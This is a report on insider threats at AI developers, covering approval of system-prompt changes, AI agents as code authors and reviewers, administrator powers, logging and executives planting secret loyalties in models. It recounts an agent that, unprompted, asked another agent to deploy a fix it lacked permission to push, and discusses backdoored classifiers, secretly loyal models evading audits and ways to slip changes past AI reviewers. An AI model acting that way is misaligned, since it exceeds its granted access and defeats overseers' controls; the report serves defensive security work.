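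If the account is accurate, a developer can run such a check on a live service, and signing can detect a rare fault. A signature on the tokens can reveal that something altered them between internal systems, but it doesn't replace verification because it doesn't by itself show which weights produced them. Anthropic doesn't state what share of answers the prototype checks, how often it raises false alarms, or whether anyone has tested it by deliberately swapping a model. One of the researchers behind the seed method works at Anthropic, but the company doesn't say whether the prototype uses that method.

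Even a perfect verifier would approve the answers of a model trained on poisoned data if that model was the approved one. It could also miss an altered system prompt. The verifier has to give the trusted model the same text that the server used, and if it takes the prompt from the server's records, the two sets of answers will match even if an insider altered the prompt. The verifier should insert the approved prompt itself or check the recorded one against the approved hash. People who can't change the servers should control the verifier, its copy of the weights and the seeds, since an administrator who controlled these as well as the servers could swap the model and the reference together.

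## AI agents as authors and reviewers of changes

Two-party approval is harder to apply when an employee directs an AI agent, a program that uses a language model and tools such as a code editor to carry out a task. If the employee's agent writes a change and another agent approves it, the code host records two accounts, but only one person has agreed to the change.

Only humans can be trusted persons under SLSA, so an agent's approval doesn't satisfy its two-person rule. Other rules were written without agents in mind. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo on US government security, notes that most existing definitions of insider risk refer to a person or to personnel. A company that uses agents therefore has to decide for itself who the two parties to a change are.

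### Counting the people behind a change

It helps to identify who chose the content of a change or checked it. An engineer who tells an agent to cut the chatbot's answers from 200 words to 100 has chosen the content, even if she never opens the file. GitLab's *Composite identity* likewise treats prompting an AI to write code as equivalent to writing it yourself.

| Who writes the change | Who approves it | People who have agreed |
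|---|---|---|
| The engineer | A colleague | Two |
| The engineer's agent | A colleague who reads the change | Two |
| The engineer's agent | The engineer | One |
| The engineer's agent | An AI reviewer | One |
| The engineer's agent | A colleague's agent, using his login | One, although the record shows two |
| An agent running on a schedule | One employee | One, because nobody asked for this particular change |

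A reviewer's AI agent can click the approval button for him if it has access to his logged-in session, and this is the hardest case to spot. For sensitive files, the company can require the reviewer to touch his hardware key for each approval, though he could still do so without reading the change.

### Anthropic's account of its own practice

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude produces about 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. An internal version of an agent called Claude Tag merges more than half of all code. Engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. These are the company's own figures, and Clinton doesn't explain how it calculated them.

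Human review became the bottleneck once most developers were running several agents at a time. Anthropic now sorts its code by risk and reserves human review for regulated or critical code. Some entire codebases keep strict human approval. Elsewhere, conventional scanning tools and several AI agents review each change, with each agent looking for a narrow class of problem. The company logs every automated approval and the reasons for it, and people check a sample weighted towards riskier changes.

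Clinton says engineers own the final approval, but he also describes code that Claude both reviews and merges. For that code, "final approval" can hardly mean that a person reads each change before it takes effect. He doesn't say which risk tier Claude's system prompts are in.

The share of changes that receive substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Clinton attributes the increase to growing confidence in the findings, because the agents must now write a proof that each one is valid. But the figure doesn't measure the share of faults caught, and it would also rise if the code under review had more faults. He also reports that the automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website. That is closer to a catch rate, although it was estimated in hindsight and covers accidental bugs.

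He lists compromised or manipulated agents, poisoned outside software and ordinary security flaws as threats, but not an employee who deliberately directs an agent to make a harmful change. The design fits that list, because an agent tricked by text on a website has no accomplice among the human staff. But with automated approval, a malicious employee doesn't need to persuade another person to approve the change.

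A similar weakness may exist earlier in the process. Anthropic lets teams approve their own projects if Claude rates the launch low-risk. The rating relies partly on a design document the team provides, so a team member could leave out details that would raise the rating. The system also searches the company's internal records for missing context, which makes an omission harder to hide.

### An agent that went through another agent

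When an alert goes off at Anthropic, an incident-response agent reads the production logs, looks for the cause and sometimes drafts a fix. It can only read those logs, write new documents and post in company channels, so it can't deploy anything.

After a model upgrade, the agent sent a Slack message asking another Claude instance, which could write code, to push the fix. According to Clinton, the agent did this on its own initiative. A human review gate stopped the change, as the company had intended.

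The agent had stayed within its three permissions. Its permission to post in company channels, which had looked harmless, let it change code once another agent in those channels would act on its messages. Clinton concludes that the boundary should be drawn "around access and actions" rather than around a model's instructions or what people believe it can do. The old model might have followed an instruction not to deploy fixes while the new one did not, but withholding a permission restricts both models equally.

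A company has to count an agent's permissions together with those of every agent that will act on its requests. It can limit the total by making the second agent work with the requester's permissions instead of its own. The server would then reject any code change that a log-reading agent requested. Anthropic still allows agents to message each other, and Clinton says they now routinely do so over Slack, where people can read the exchange.

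### How many flaws AI reviewers find

The strongest recent measurements use bugs from the history of real projects. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) traced 1,000 confirmed bugs in 98 open-source projects to the changes that introduced them. They then asked AI agents to review those changes without telling them that a bug existed. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, at an average cost of about $3. A model from five months earlier did so 47.7% of the time.

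Performance fell by up to 25.5% on changes from two private repositories at a large company, partly because only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Problems in a system prompt are probably even less likely to be visible in the changed lines, because the effect of a new line depends on the model and on every other line.

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight leading models on 265 changes that had introduced security flaws into nine major systems, including Firefox. The models caught between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. Specialised security tools didn't reliably help. OpenAI's lowered the detection rate by 8.3 points, mostly because of cases where it reported nothing, while Anthropic's raised it by 7.7 points at a higher cost.

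In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the best systems caught only about a third of known defects. Its two main test set-ups couldn't run code or use tools, which may explain part of the difference. The benchmark also shows why comment counts are a poor measure of review. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the known defects, even though 78% of its comments were useful. *CR-Bench-v2* recommends letting agents assist human reviewers but not letting them decide what gets merged.

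People and agents miss different bugs. Of the open-source bugs in the first study, the original human reviewers caught about half, the best agent caught 71.9%, and at least one of the two caught 82.1%. Using both would catch that many only if people reviewed just as carefully with the agent's comments in front of them. The same paper cites a controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved no time.

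Like the Linux catch rates, these figures presumably reflect honest mistakes, so they are weak evidence about disguised changes. Some agents also trusted misleading descriptions or code comments, which a malicious author could use to hide a change. The company could give one AI reviewer the change without its description and have another compare the description with the text. It should also log the reviews that authors run privately before submitting, because an author can use them to revise a change until the reviewer finds nothing. Several near-identical drafts just before an approval would merit human review.

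### Whether several reviewers share blind spots

Clinton prefers many narrow reviewers to a single general one. He argues that they "do not share biases and blindspots", that one can catch another's mistake, and that none has to spread its effort too thinly. The argument about effort is plausible, because different instructions direct a model's attention to different problems, as they do for people.

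The claim about blind spots is harder to accept if every reviewer is a copy of Claude. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models tend to make the same errors, especially models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. More accurate models also had more errors in common. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studied panels of models that grade other models' answers and found that nine judges were equivalent to roughly two independent ones. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

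If five AI reviewers each caught 40% of disguised changes and worked independently, at least one would object to 92% of those changes (1 − 0.6⁵). If the five performed only as well as two independent reviewers, the figure would be 64%. The comparison is rough because the judges decided by majority, whereas a single objection can stop a code change.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors, all produced by Claude Opus 4.6 according to the run logs. Two separate reviews by that model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. Pairs of reviews by the same Claude model had 52% of their findings in common, compared with 37% to 46% for pairs that mixed Claude with another developer's model. Giving the same model a fresh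 context, without the conversation in which it had written the material, had no clear effect on which errors it found.

The experiment is weak evidence on its own. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also couldn't check the records of the Claude reviews against the model's original output. The material was in Korean, and the scoring software may have scored reviews written in English too low.

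None of these studies tested Anthropic's arrangement of giving reviewers deliberately separate tasks, which may work better than repeating the same review. Yang, He and colleagues found that multi-agent review improved detection by 4.7% at 5.55 times the cost, while a single agent prompted to explore more improved it by up to 5.8% at 10% more cost. An AI developer can measure how much reviewers' misses overlap by giving every reviewer the same planted flaws and counting how many they all miss. Clinton says Anthropic's security team tries to slip malicious changes past new AI reviewers, which can only comment until they have earned trust, but he gives no results.

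If a company uses only its own model to write and review code, tampering with that model gives the agent that writes the code and the agents that review it the same fault. Using at least one review agent that runs another developer's model would help, if the company is willing to show its code to a competitor's model.

### What a sample of approvals can catch

If people check only some automated approvals, most bad changes will escape inspection. Clinton doesn't say what share Anthropic samples, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose people inspect 5% of automated approvals at random and notice half of the bad changes they see:

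chance of catching one bad change = 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%

chance of catching at least one of ten = 1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%

An employee would have to make almost 120 bad changes before the chance of catching at least one reached 95%. A sample like this is useful for estimating how often AI reviewers miss ordinary mistakes, but it is a poor defence against someone who only needs to change one line once.

Weighting the sample by risk raises the chance of catching a bad change where it could do the most harm. Suppose there are 1,000 automated approvals a week, 100 of them high-risk, and staff have time for 50 inspections, each of which has a 50% chance of spotting a bad change. If 40 of the inspections go to high-risk changes, the chance of catching a bad one there rises to 20%, while the chance for the other 900 falls to about 0.6%. The insider then has a reason to make her change look low-risk. The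 rating should therefore depend on things she can't easily influence, such as which service uses the file and how many people it reaches, and not on her description of the change.

Sampling also happens after approval, so users may have received altered answers before anyone checks the change. Finding a bad change is more useful if the company then rereads every change the same person directed, whichever agent made it. That requires a record of who directed each change.

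For a system prompt there is little reason to sample at all, because a colleague can read every edit before it goes live.

### Accounts and signatures for agents

An agent should have its own account, with only the permissions its task needs, and the record of what it does should also name the person responsible. GitLab does this with a "composite identity", an access token that belongs to the agent's account and carries the ID of the person who started the task. The server allows an action only if both the agent and the person have permission for it. An engineer who can't edit the prompt repository therefore can't use an agent to edit it, even if the agent has permission.

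GitLab's *Composite Identity*, a guide for the company's own developers, explains why a merge request opened by an agent must name the engineer directing it as the author. GitLab normally stops people from approving their own requests. If the agent's account were the author, the engineer could direct the agent and then approve its work as though she were an independent reviewer. In the commit, the agent is usually the author and the engineer the committer, so a project that bars committers from approving also bars her. Audit entries record that the agent acted "on behalf of" the engineer.

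GitHub reaches the same result differently. The cloud agent in its AI assistant, Copilot, is listed as the author of its commits, with the person who gave it the task as co-author. If the repository requires approvals, GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that this person's approval doesn't count towards the required number.

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has signed its commits since April 2026, according to *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). Before then, it couldn't work in repositories that required signatures. The signature also covers the line naming the engineer as co-author, but it is the agent's signature, and the engineer doesn't sign with her own key. Each commit also contains a permanent link to the agent's session log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). An investigator can use the log to see why the agent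 made the change, a record that most commits written by people lack.

The main gap is agents that run without a request from a person. On GitLab, a scheduled automation runs under its own service account, which is recorded as both author and committer. Because no person is linked to that account, the rule against approving your own agent's work applies to nobody, and the engineer who wrote the automation's instructions may be free to approve the result. GitHub attributes the work to whoever created the automation and bars that person from approving it. But a colleague whose message triggers the automation could influence the change without being its recorded author, and may still be free to approve it. The safest rule bars everyone whose text went into the agent's instructions from approving the change, and requires two human approvals if no person directed it.

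GitLab's *Require additional approvals for merge requests with AI-authored commits* records a customer's request for a similar rule, which would require two human approvals for changes by AI accounts and one for changes by people. Two approvals are necessary when an agent works by itself. If an employee directed the agent, she counts as one of the two people required, so approval from one independent colleague is enough.

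### AI approvals on code hosts

By default, GitHub Copilot's reviews are comments and don't count as approvals. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September that administrators could let Copilot's approval count towards the required number. The feature is in public preview. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, and administrators can limit its approvals to certain file paths.

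If a repository requires one approval and lets Copilot give it, an engineer can merge her own change without a second person reading it. Five days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to changes written by bots, including Copilot's own agent. The September announcement doesn't specify whether Copilot's approval can count for those changes. If it can, barring the engineer from approving her agent's work would achieve little, because no person would need to approve it.

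GitLab's *Support request for changes and approvals with Duo Code Review* proposes a more flexible arrangement, in which each organisation decides whether its AI reviewer's approval should count, be required in addition to human approval, or be only advisory. Requiring both approvals is the best choice against insiders, because the AI reviewer could then stop a change that a tired colleague had approved, but couldn't approve one without a human.

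Whoever writes the AI reviewer's instructions has some control over its verdict. Copilot reads its instructions from files in the repository, and GitHub says Copilot uses the versions in the branch under review so that people can test edits before merging them. The author of a change can therefore alter the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request. The edit appears in the list of changed files, but someone has to check the list to notice it. A company can assign named human owners to these files, require the owners' approval for changes, and exclude the files from the paths that Copilot may approve.

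GitLab treats the instructions for its coding agents much as an AI developer should treat a system prompt. According to its review guide, GitLab requires a dedicated review for every change to the folder that holds these instructions, because a mistake affects every contributor's agents at once. Software generates some of the files each week from the company's documentation, and a person must compare these updates with the documentation before they are merged.

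Other settings can remove a human check without changing the number of required approvals. When Copilot's agent uploads a change, GitHub normally waits for a person's permission before running the repository's automated jobs, which may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators skip this step. GitLab's *Service Account & Access Token Exceptions for Merge Request Approval Policies* describes a feature, added in version 18.2, that lets chosen service accounts bypass approval policies entirely. Any employee who can direct such an account can use its exemption, so the ban on exempt accounts in the prompt repository should cover agents too.

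Changing these settings should require two people, as changing the prompt does. Otherwise, one administrator could turn on Copilot approvals and reduce the number of people needed for a change from two to one, without writing or approving anything.

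## Administrators, executives and emergency access

An administrator who can lower the number of approvals required for a prompt change from two to one can then change the prompt alone. Several people who have no role in the prompt repository can also change it alone. A company can find all of these people by working out its smallest sufficient group, the fewest people who can together put a change into production by any route.

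### Working out the smallest sufficient group

The company lists every route by which a change can reach users, such as a merge into main, an edit to the live settings or a login to a server. For each route it counts the fewest people who can complete it, and then it takes the lowest count:

smallest sufficient group = min(n₁, n₂, …, nₖ)

Here n₁ is the fewest people who can complete the first route, and k is the number of routes.

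A hypothetical company has 300 engineers, who can all propose and approve changes under two-party approval. It also has 16 administrators, none of whom holds two roles.

| Route | People who have it | Fewest needed |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a change and get a colleague's approval | 300 engineers | 2 |
| Suspend the approval rule | 5 repository administrators | 1 |
| Take over two engineers' accounts | 3 identity administrators | 1 |
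| Edit the prompt on a running server | 8 server administrators | 1 |

Any one of 16 people (5 + 3 + 8) can alter the model or its prompts alone. If two of the identity administrators also ran servers, the total would be 14, because those two would be counted only once.

Requiring a second reviewer would raise the first row to three, but the company's result would stay at one. Fixing a single administrator role wouldn't change the result either. The result rises to two only when the company has closed every route that one person could use alone. The next table shows this, with each row adding a measure to those above it.

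| Measure | People who can still act alone | Smallest sufficient group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 1 |
| A second person confirms every change to the repository's rules | 11 | 1 |
| A second administrator confirms every login reset, new device and new identity | 8 | 1 |
| A second person approves every change on a live server | 0 | 2 |

With the last measure in place, two administrators with the same role could still conspire. There are 41 such pairs across the three roles (10 + 3 + 28), compared with 44,850 possible pairs of engineers.

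A company that can't yet remove a route that lets one person act alone can still lower its risk by giving fewer people access to it. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of turning malicious or losing control of an account. Cutting the number of people from 16 to four would lower the chance of at least one case in a year from about 1.6% to 0.4%.

The count is most likely to be wrong when it relies on job titles. Anyone who can grant herself a role counts as holding it, so a manager who can add names to the list of server administrators counts as one, even if she has never logged in to a server. If an AI agent has server access, the person who directs it counts as having that access.

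*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) recommends that developers give regulators approximate numbers of employees and contractors at each level of access to internal models. Those numbers would help fill in the middle column of the first table. Regulators would also need the right-hand column, because 300 people who need each other's agreement to act may be a smaller risk than three who can act alone.

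### What each administrator can do

The invented company leaves out three roles that most real ones have: build administrators, cloud administrators and the holders of signing keys.

| Role | Power | Trace it leaves | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository administrator | Suspend or edit the approval rules | Log entries for the edits, and a merge without the usual approval | A second person confirms edits to the rules |
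| Identity administrator | Act as one or more colleagues | A login reset or new device shortly before an approval | A second administrator confirms it, and approval rights pause afterwards |
| Build administrator | Change what comes out of an approved commit | Possibly none, unless an independent rebuild gives a different hash | Two build services under different administrators |
| Server administrator | Change the prompt or program on a running machine | A login record, and a wrong hash if the machine reports honestly | No permanent logins, and checks that another team runs |
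| Cloud administrator | Grant himself the server powers, replace stored files or switch off logging | Entries in the cloud provider's own log | Separate cloud accounts for production, builds and logs, each with different administrators |
| Holder of a signing key | Make an unapproved package or checkpoint pass as approved | A valid signature with no matching build or approval | A key that signs only for approved jobs, or one split among several holders |

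An AI company may keep its servers, build machines and storage in one cloud account, and whoever controls that account can reach everything in it. Cloud administrators are easy to overlook because they seldom work on the chatbot. The cloud provider's own staff may have similar power over the underlying machines. A company that builds its own data centres depends less on the provider's staff but has to guard against its own technicians and contractors. In October 2026 Anthropic added security goals for data centres and computing platforms, which it said matter more as it builds its own sites and runs more software directly on physical machines.

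Separating duties means dividing these powers so that no one person can both make a change and hide it. A large company can assign the powers in each row of the table to a different team. A start-up with five infrastructure engineers can't, and it should begin by giving control of the logs to someone who holds none of the other powers. This keeps every action by an administrator on record.

Temporary access reduces the time that administrators hold their powers. Eight server administrators with permanent access have a combined total of about 70,000 hours of access a year. If each needs it for only five hours a month, temporary access cuts that total to 480 hours. Somebody who steals an administrator's login on a random night will then usually be unable to use those powers. Temporary access does less to stop a malicious administrator, who can invent a reason to request it. The colleague who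 reviews the request should therefore approve a specific command or script where possible, rather than an hour of unrestricted access.

### Splitting a signing key

A company can also divide a secret key so that several people must cooperate to use it. The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, is based on the geometric fact that two points determine a straight line but one point does not.

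Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three employees should be able to recover it. The company picks a line that starts at height 7 and rises by a random amount per step, say 3:

height at x = 7 + 3x

The three employees receive the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can draw the line and find its height at x = 0. An employee with only the first point learns nothing about that height, because a line through one point could have any height at x = 0. Real systems use very large whole numbers and arithmetic that wraps round at a fixed prime. To require three employees instead of two, a system uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

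If the holders of a split key combine their shares to sign something, whoever controls the computer they use can copy the whole key. Threshold signatures avoid this because each holder's device computes part of the signature, and the parts are then combined without the whole key ever existing in one place.

If a signing key is split among five people so that any three can use it together, the company can still sign when two are ill or have left, but it can no longer use the key if three shares are lost. Splitting suits keys that people use a few times a year, such as the one that authorises all the others. Few companies would gather three people to sign each of several hundred daily builds, so an automatic service signs those, and the key holders use the split key to authorise that service.

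### Emergency access

Emergency access lets staff skip normal approval during an outage or attack. This creates another route to production, and if one person can use it to install any prompt, the smallest group able to make an unapproved change is again one person.

Companies can't simply abolish emergency access. Fixing a bad update can't always wait until a reviewer is available, and switching off one feature may not be enough to contain the problem. The approval system itself may also have failed. If the identity provider is down, nobody can log in to repair it or anything else. When a company offers no official emergency procedure, its engineers tend to find unofficial ways in, such as a shared password or an administrator role that somebody forgot to remove, and these leave a poorer record than a proper procedure would.

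A good emergency procedure limits what one person can do alone. For a chatbot, the most useful limit is to let that person restore a recently approved version but not write new instructions. Restoring a version is enough in most emergencies. Someone acting alone could still cause harm by bringing back an old fault, so the procedure should block any version that the company withdrew for safety reasons.

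Some emergencies do need new text, for example if every recent version has the same fault. The company can then require two people from the on-call staff. If each answers within ten minutes 95% of the time, independently of the others, two people on call will both answer about 90% of the time. That is worse than relying on one. With three on call and any two sufficient, the figure rises to 99.3%:

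3 × 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.95³ ≈ 0.993

A telephone failure could still cut off all three, so the true figure would be somewhat lower.

Emergency access should expire automatically, perhaps after an hour, because people who have just fixed an outage forget to give it back. Using it should also immediately alert the security team and a manager outside the engineer's team, through a system the engineer can't silence. Without harming honest engineers, this forces a dishonest one to explain within minutes why there was an emergency.

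Someone who took no part reviews each use of emergency access, ideally the next working day. The reviewer compares the commands that were run with the stated reason and checks that the emergency was real. The company then puts any change that is still live through normal approval or reverts it. If the company uses emergency access every week, it probably has a slow approval process or a fragile service, and staff will stop paying attention to announcements of its use, which would make it easier for an attacker to use it unnoticed.

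Many companies keep an emergency account that doesn't depend on the normal login system, in case that system fails. The account's hardware key can be kept in a safe that two people must open together.

### Logs that administrators cannot edit

Most of the countermeasures above depend on a surviving record of the administrator's action. An administrator who controls the machine that stores the log can delete that record, so the log needs three kinds of protection.

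**Separate custody** means that each log entry goes immediately to a store that other people run, with its own logins. The administrator might still stop his machine from sending entries. Numbering the entries exposes gaps, such as a jump from 4,009 to 4,013, and an alarm can go off if a regular "still running" message fails to arrive. Under the strictest arrangement, no action can proceed until the store confirms that it has the entry. That would block urgent repairs whenever the store was down, so it suits edits to the approval rules better than emergency access.

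**An append-only structure** lets people add entries but reveals any change to existing ones. Each entry's hash includes the hash before it:

hashₙ = H(hashₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

As with Git commits, altering one entry changes every later hash, but the person who runs the store could recalculate them all. Write-once drives, which Banerjee and Aarne suggest for training data, can't be overwritten, but someone with physical access could replace them.

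**Outside witnesses** close that gap by keeping the latest hash where the company can't reach it. Suppose the log has 1,000 entries on Monday and 1,200 on Tuesday. A witness holds Monday's hash, checks that Tuesday's log begins with the same 1,000 entries, and signs Tuesday's hash. It can do this without downloading the whole log. If the log arranges its hashes in a tree, where each hash covers the two below it, a proof for a million entries takes only about 20 hashes. The witness could be an audit firm, a university or another company. It sees only hashes, so it learns none of the developer's secrets.

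Several witnesses are better than one, because a dishonest operator might show auditors one log and employees another. If there are five witnesses and every reader requires three signatures, two conflicting versions would need six signatures in total, so at least one witness would have to sign both.

Witnesses can confirm that no one has removed or altered log entries, but not that the entries are true or that every action the administrator took was logged. The entries also have to contain useful information. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging who approved each model deployment, what testing took place and how the company intended the model to behave. An investigator can then compare the intended behaviour with the model's actual behaviour.

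### Anthropic's plan for central records

In its safety roadmap, Anthropic aims to reach an "eyes on everything" state for its internal AI development by 1 January 2027. The company plans to keep comprehensive, central records of all its critical development activities, not just those of administrators, and to use AI to analyse them for security threats and concerning behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI models. Its stated reasons include preventing theft and sabotage and making sure that nobody has manipulated the training of its models. Anthropic kept this target when it revised the roadmap on 19 October 2026.

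Central records would help detect tampering that involves several systems. A login reset, an approval ten minutes later and a new checkpoint that evening may each look ordinary to the team that sees it. A program that analyzes all three logs could connect the events. No team of people could review everything that thousands of employees and agents do, so some automatic analysis is unavoidable.

False alarms could overwhelm the people who investigate them. Suppose the records gain a million entries a day, and the analysis wrongly flags one in 10,000. Staff would face 100 false alarms a day. If there were one real case a month, they would face about 3,000 false alarms for each real one. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers who use AI monitors on their models report what share of known bad behaviour the monitors catch and how often they raise false alarms. The same two figures would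 show whether Anthropic's system works for monitoring people.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that an attacker who can reach the training pipeline could also compromise the monitor, the model that analyses development records. It cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens messages. The poisoning did so little other damage that testers could miss it. The monitor does a different task, so the number may not apply to it. A company should still treat anyone who can retrain or reconfigure the monitor as one of the powerful administrators, and it could run a second monitor built on another developer's model.

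Such a system also gives its owners a detailed view of the staff. An employee collecting documents for a regulator may look much like one preparing a theft. The published goal does not specify who would investigate an alert about a senior executive, or whether executives could see alerts about employees who had complained about them.

### Executives as insiders

All the measures so far depend on the company wanting to stop the change. Suppose the chief executive tells the product team to make the chatbot more favourable to a law the company is lobbying for. One engineer writes the new prompt line and another approves it. Both sign with their own hardware keys, the build matches what they signed, and every server reports the approved hash. If company policy lets the chief executive decide such things, the change is authorised and isn't an insider modification. Users and the board may still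 know nothing about it.

The smallest sufficient group describes this case badly, because two engineers took part but one person decided. The number of people who would know about the change also matters. If all 300 engineers can read the prompt repository, an improper order has up to 300 potential witnesses, but the chief executive could reduce that to four by moving the prompt to a repository that only four people can open. Keeping the prompt readable across the company is therefore an easy protection, although it makes leaks more likely. Banerjee and Aarne recommend dividing knowledge of the data filters among teams so that no insider understands the whole, but acknowledge that this concentrates power in the few researchers who do.

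Banerjee and Aarne single out executives for scrutiny. Senior leaders can often override security controls, describe unusual access as a business need and influence the internal reviews that might question it. A sudden advance in AI could also pressure or strongly tempt them to make a very capable system serve them personally. A chief executive might use such a system to shape public debate or run agents that advance private interests.

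Banerjee and Aarne cite precedents from other industries, namely Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, because software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and behaved differently on the road, much as a backdoored model might behave well until it met its trigger. The cases show that leaders of large companies sometimes deceive regulators and the public, but not how often AI executives would. No public case has established that an AI executive secretly altered a model for personal gain.

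*AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, examines an extreme outcome in which a small group uses AI to seize power. It identifies hard-to-detect secret loyalties as one risk factor. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* applies the term more broadly than Banerjee and Aarne do, to any model that somebody has deliberately made to advance a particular actor's interests without telling the people who use, operate or audit it. The actor could be a state, a company or one of its executives, and the model might act on the loyalty only when given a password.

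*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that a traditional coup needs many human conspirators, any of whom might refuse, whereas advanced AI systems could do much of the conspirators' work. In its hypothetical scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next system and gradually use it to gain power. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* ranks company leaders among the greatest concerns because senior executives and technical leads have direct access to training systems and to models without the usual safeguards.

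How much access an executive has varies. A chief executive who has never started a training run may be able to do less unaided than a junior researcher. Banerjee and Aarne also note that junior staff attract less attention. An executive who needs engineers has to persuade them, and any of them could refuse or tell someone. AI agents weaken this protection. If an agent can prepare the data, start the training and write the deployment request, the executive needs fewer people, and the people still involved may see only a routine request for approval.

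The law may deter executives less than it deters thieves. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved, but other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To their knowledge, nobody has tested that act against an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access. Prosecution would presumably be even harder if company policy authorized the defendant to make the change.

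### Checks on executives, and the case for company authority

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that developers adopt zero-trust control of access to the training pipeline, "including for executives". Zero trust means that a system checks every request, regardless of the requester's rank or location. A chief executive would have no administrator role, and software would treat her requests like anyone else's. She couldn't make a change herself, but she could still order one, so somebody she doesn't command has to be able to find out.

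The board of directors could reserve certain decisions for itself, such as changes to who approves the system prompt or any exemption for an executive. It could also have the head of security report to a board committee, and let only that committee dismiss him. But directors can't usefully read every prompt edit, and a founder who controls most of the votes can replace them. Informing employees as well as directors makes it harder to change policy quietly, because employees who know what the company has promised can more easily notice when it does something else. Anthropic redacts parts of its public roadmap, but gives the full version to all its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in choosing directors.

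Published prompts let users judge some of a model's instructions, but a public copy can quickly fall out of date, as xAI's repository did. Users also can't learn anything about the model's weights from its prompts, and an executive with a long-term plan would prefer to hide a loyalty in the weights.

Outside auditors could look deeper, depending on their access. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted a loyalty in models of three sizes, then tried to expose it through black-box auditing, where the auditor can question the model but can't see its weights. Across five levels of auditor access and knowledge, detection remained low overall, though it improved once the auditor knew whom the model served. Monitoring the training data, by contrast, reliably identified the poisoned examples. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*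 is less optimistic about data checks, because other experiments have passed traits to models through examples that look harmless. Both papers suggest that an auditor who can only chat with the finished model will probably miss such a loyalty. Access to the training records improves the auditor's chances, provided the executive can't choose which records the auditor sees.

Anthropic says it has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support such evaluators, including who funds them and what protects their independence. An auditor whom the chief executive can dismiss is unlikely to be a strong check on her. A government auditor also has its own interests. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret loyalties in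 government AI* argues that a company whose government contracts depend on an official evaluation will learn to anticipate the administration's preferences even without pressure.

Protected reporting may be the most practical check for now, because the engineers who receive an improper order know about it before anyone else. Delaney and colleagues suggest that developers report whether they have confidential channels for employees who believe someone is trying to manipulate or coerce them. These channels have to reach someone outside the executive's control, such as the board committee or, where the law provides for it, a regulator. Engineers also need evidence of the order. If the change record must name the person who requested the change as well as its author and reviewer, the two engineers have a reason to insist on logging a spoken order, since they would otherwise be left responsible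 for a change they didn't want.

Companies can reasonably reply that they are legally responsible for their products and need the authority to direct them. Somebody has to decide how a chatbot handles elections, medical questions and insults, and no decision will satisfy everyone. Banerjee and Aarne themselves observe that news networks have editorial policies and social media platforms moderate content, so the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is already blurred. Requiring a board to approve each change would slow improvements and make the product more dangerous in an emergency. Publishing every filter setting would help people evade the filters.

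This reply defends the power to decide persuasively, but it is much less persuasive about secrecy. Users can allow for the bias of a chatbot that openly recommends its maker's products. A secret loyalty is by definition concealed, and a company could disclose its instructions on a short list of subjects while keeping its authority over everything else. The list might cover instructions that favour or shield the company, its owners, its executives, or a political party or candidate. An executive could still order such an instruction, but the company would have to tell the board and publish the wording.

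"Don't make unproven claims about competitors" is ordinary legal caution, but "don't discuss the lawsuit against our chief executive" is harder to classify, because it might be either caution or self-protection. The reviewer shouldn't have to decide such cases alone, particularly if the chief executive sets the reviewer's pay. The reviewer could refer them to the board committee, and the company could let the change go live before the committee decides only if it published the text.

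## What developers disclose and what rules require

Users, customers and regulators learn about these controls mostly from the developers' own documents. The latest ones cover access to model weights in some detail but contain almost nothing about who approves changes to a system prompt. The laws and codes that call for these documents also contain almost nothing about such approvals.

### What five developers have published

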